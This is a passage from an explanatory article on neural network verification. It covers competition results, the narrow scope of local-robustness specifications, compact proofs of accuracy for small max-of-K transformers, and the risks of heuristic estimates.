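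On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that the specification held in all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN could prove this for only 123. ACT may be right, but its claims were not checked. The benchmark's creators had removed almost all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose faulty verifiers. A program that always answered "holds" without analyzing the network would probably have received the same score.

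SobolBox, another competitor, searches for the network's most extreme outputs and answers "holds" if those outputs satisfy the specification. It doesn't produce proofs. It was right on all 60 problems about an aircraft taxiing controller but gave wrong answers on two of 21 problems about image generators. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

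### What the specifications cover

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The engineer picks a photograph x with a known label and a small number ε. The network must give that label to every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, or one step on a scale of 256 shades. Each of an image's 3,072 pixel values can rise by one shade, fall by one or stay the same, so a proof around one photograph covers up to 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,466. That is too many to test individually. But there are about 10^7,398 possible images of this size, so the proof covers only about one in 10^5,932 of them. Even proofs around ten thousand photographs would cover almost none of the possible images.

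The regions are small because nobody can write down the intended function for "contains a cat". Engineers can only take a photograph that a person has labelled and assume that a tiny change doesn't alter the right answer. Networks are also harder to make robust over larger regions. In the competition's data for the CIFAR-10 photographs, one network trained for changes of 2/255 was right on 83.5% of the images, and both right and provably robust on 66.0%. For the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

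Local robustness doesn't distinguish the intended function from a shortcut. If a network recognises fire trucks by a blue line, changing every pixel by one shade leaves the line in place, so a verifier could prove the network robust. A network that labelled every image "cat" would also satisfy the specification around every photograph of a cat.

Some benchmarks define the region differently. For the sentence problems, the researchers rephrased each sentence in various ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The specification failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the researchers had trained the networks to be robust on such boxes. Each failure is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Conversely, a new rephrasing might fall outside a box that the verifier has proved safe. Another benchmark uses a second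 network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only the distortions that the second network can produce.

Whether verification can reveal a fault depends on the set of inputs it covers. For the network described earlier that fails only on a particular 20-bit pattern, a verifier working on the whole domain would have to account for the neuron that detects the pattern, because the neuron's range would include the values at which it is active. Proofs that cover only small regions around ordinary inputs can all succeed and still miss the fault.

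### Compact proofs

For some tasks the intended function is easy to write down, so a specification can cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to return the largest of K numbers. With K = 4 and whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The 151 networks they trained with different random seeds had an average accuracy of 99.92% over all these inputs.

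The aim was to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy without running it on every input. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation measures the proof's length.

To shorten the proofs, the researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. Each network has one attention layer, which gives each number in the input a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to those weights. The weight depends almost entirely on the number's size, and increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. For the input 5, 9, 61, 60, the network gives about 77% of its attention to 61 and 23% to 60, so 61 gets the highest score.

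The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. In this example, the largest number is 61 and the last is 60. Suppose the network is right whenever the other places contain only 5s, 61s and 60s, and also whenever they contain only 9s, 61s and 60s. Then it must be right when 5 and 9 appear together, because a mixture of the two can't outweigh the right answer if neither can do so alone. So the proof only needs to consider combinations of three different numbers, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144.

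Even shorter proofs avoid going through all these combinations. They handle two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest, or replace part of the network with a simpler approximation and assume the worst about the error. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the operations rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
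| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Two at a time, with attention and the path around it simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly for proofs that use even fewer operations, although the networks are the same and still get 99.92% of inputs right. For comparison, a program that always answered 63 would be right 6.1% of the time.

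The correction in the table addresses the same problem as in the small ReLU network, where separate bounds ignored a connection. Suppose one part of a score is 10y and another is −10y + z, where y and z can each be 0 or 1. The sum is z, so its lowest value is 0. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1. The correction moves the second part's average over z, which is −10y + 0.5, into the first part. The parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their lowest values add up to the correct answer, 0. In the real proofs, the correction raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

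The bounds also measure how well an explanation fits a network. When Gross and colleagues simplified attention so that it depended only on a number's size, they could generally prove stronger bounds for the networks in which size did dominate attention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations for a similar reason. A poor explanation can pass a test on a sample of inputs, but an explanation has to account for every input to support a strong proof.

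A compact proof can also cover domains that are too large to enumerate. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be 64¹⁰ inputs, or about 10¹⁸. The computation required for the proof based on three numbers grows with the square of K, so it would increase only about sixfold.

For measuring average accuracy alone, however, sampling is a strong alternative to a proof. A test on 10,000 random inputs would estimate the accuracy of one of these networks to within 1.4 points with 95% confidence, while the best of the shorter proofs gives a lower bound more than 4 points below the true accuracy. But the proof's bound is certain, and the calculation also identifies inputs on which the network must be right.

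### How small errors weaken a proof

The shorter proofs fail mainly because of the parts of the network that nobody has explained. Gross and colleagues could approximate each matrix that determines attention quite accurately with a much simpler one. But the proof has to allow for the worst way the leftover errors could combine when the matrices are multiplied. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

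Suppose a score contains 100 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Together they shift the score by 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 if their signs are random and independent, because most of them cancel. If the right answer leads by 0.5, a shift of 0.1 doesn't change the result, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 1 and so can't rule out a mistake. More layers make this worse, because if each layer could at worst double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024.

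Gross and colleagues studied one-layer networks. They suspect that for larger networks, there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could be very accurate without there being a short proof of its accuracy.

### Estimates without a guarantee

One alternative to a proof is a reasoned estimate of a network's behaviour, calculated from its weights by treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason why they are related. In the example of the 100 errors, the estimate would use 0.1 instead of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with such "typical-case heuristic guarantees", and cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022). The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed developing this approach.

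Such an estimate can be badly wrong if it misses a dependence between units. An example is the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each unit is active for half the inputs, and when active, its output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the two units were independent, both would be active for a quarter of the inputs, and their sum would exceed 1 in half of those cases. The estimate would be that y exceeds 1 on 12.5% of inputs, but it never does. Someone who noticed that the units are never active together could correct the estimate, but the original calculation gives no sign of the error.

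A bound from a valid proof can be too low to be useful, but it is never higher than the true accuracy. An estimate can be too high or too low, so the method that produces it needs to be tested. Wu and Hilton could test their estimates of rare outputs because they had measured the true probabilities on small models. Engineers would most want such estimates for large networks and for failures too rare to measure, where no one can check them this way. They would have to assume that the method works as well there as it did on smaller networks and more common events.
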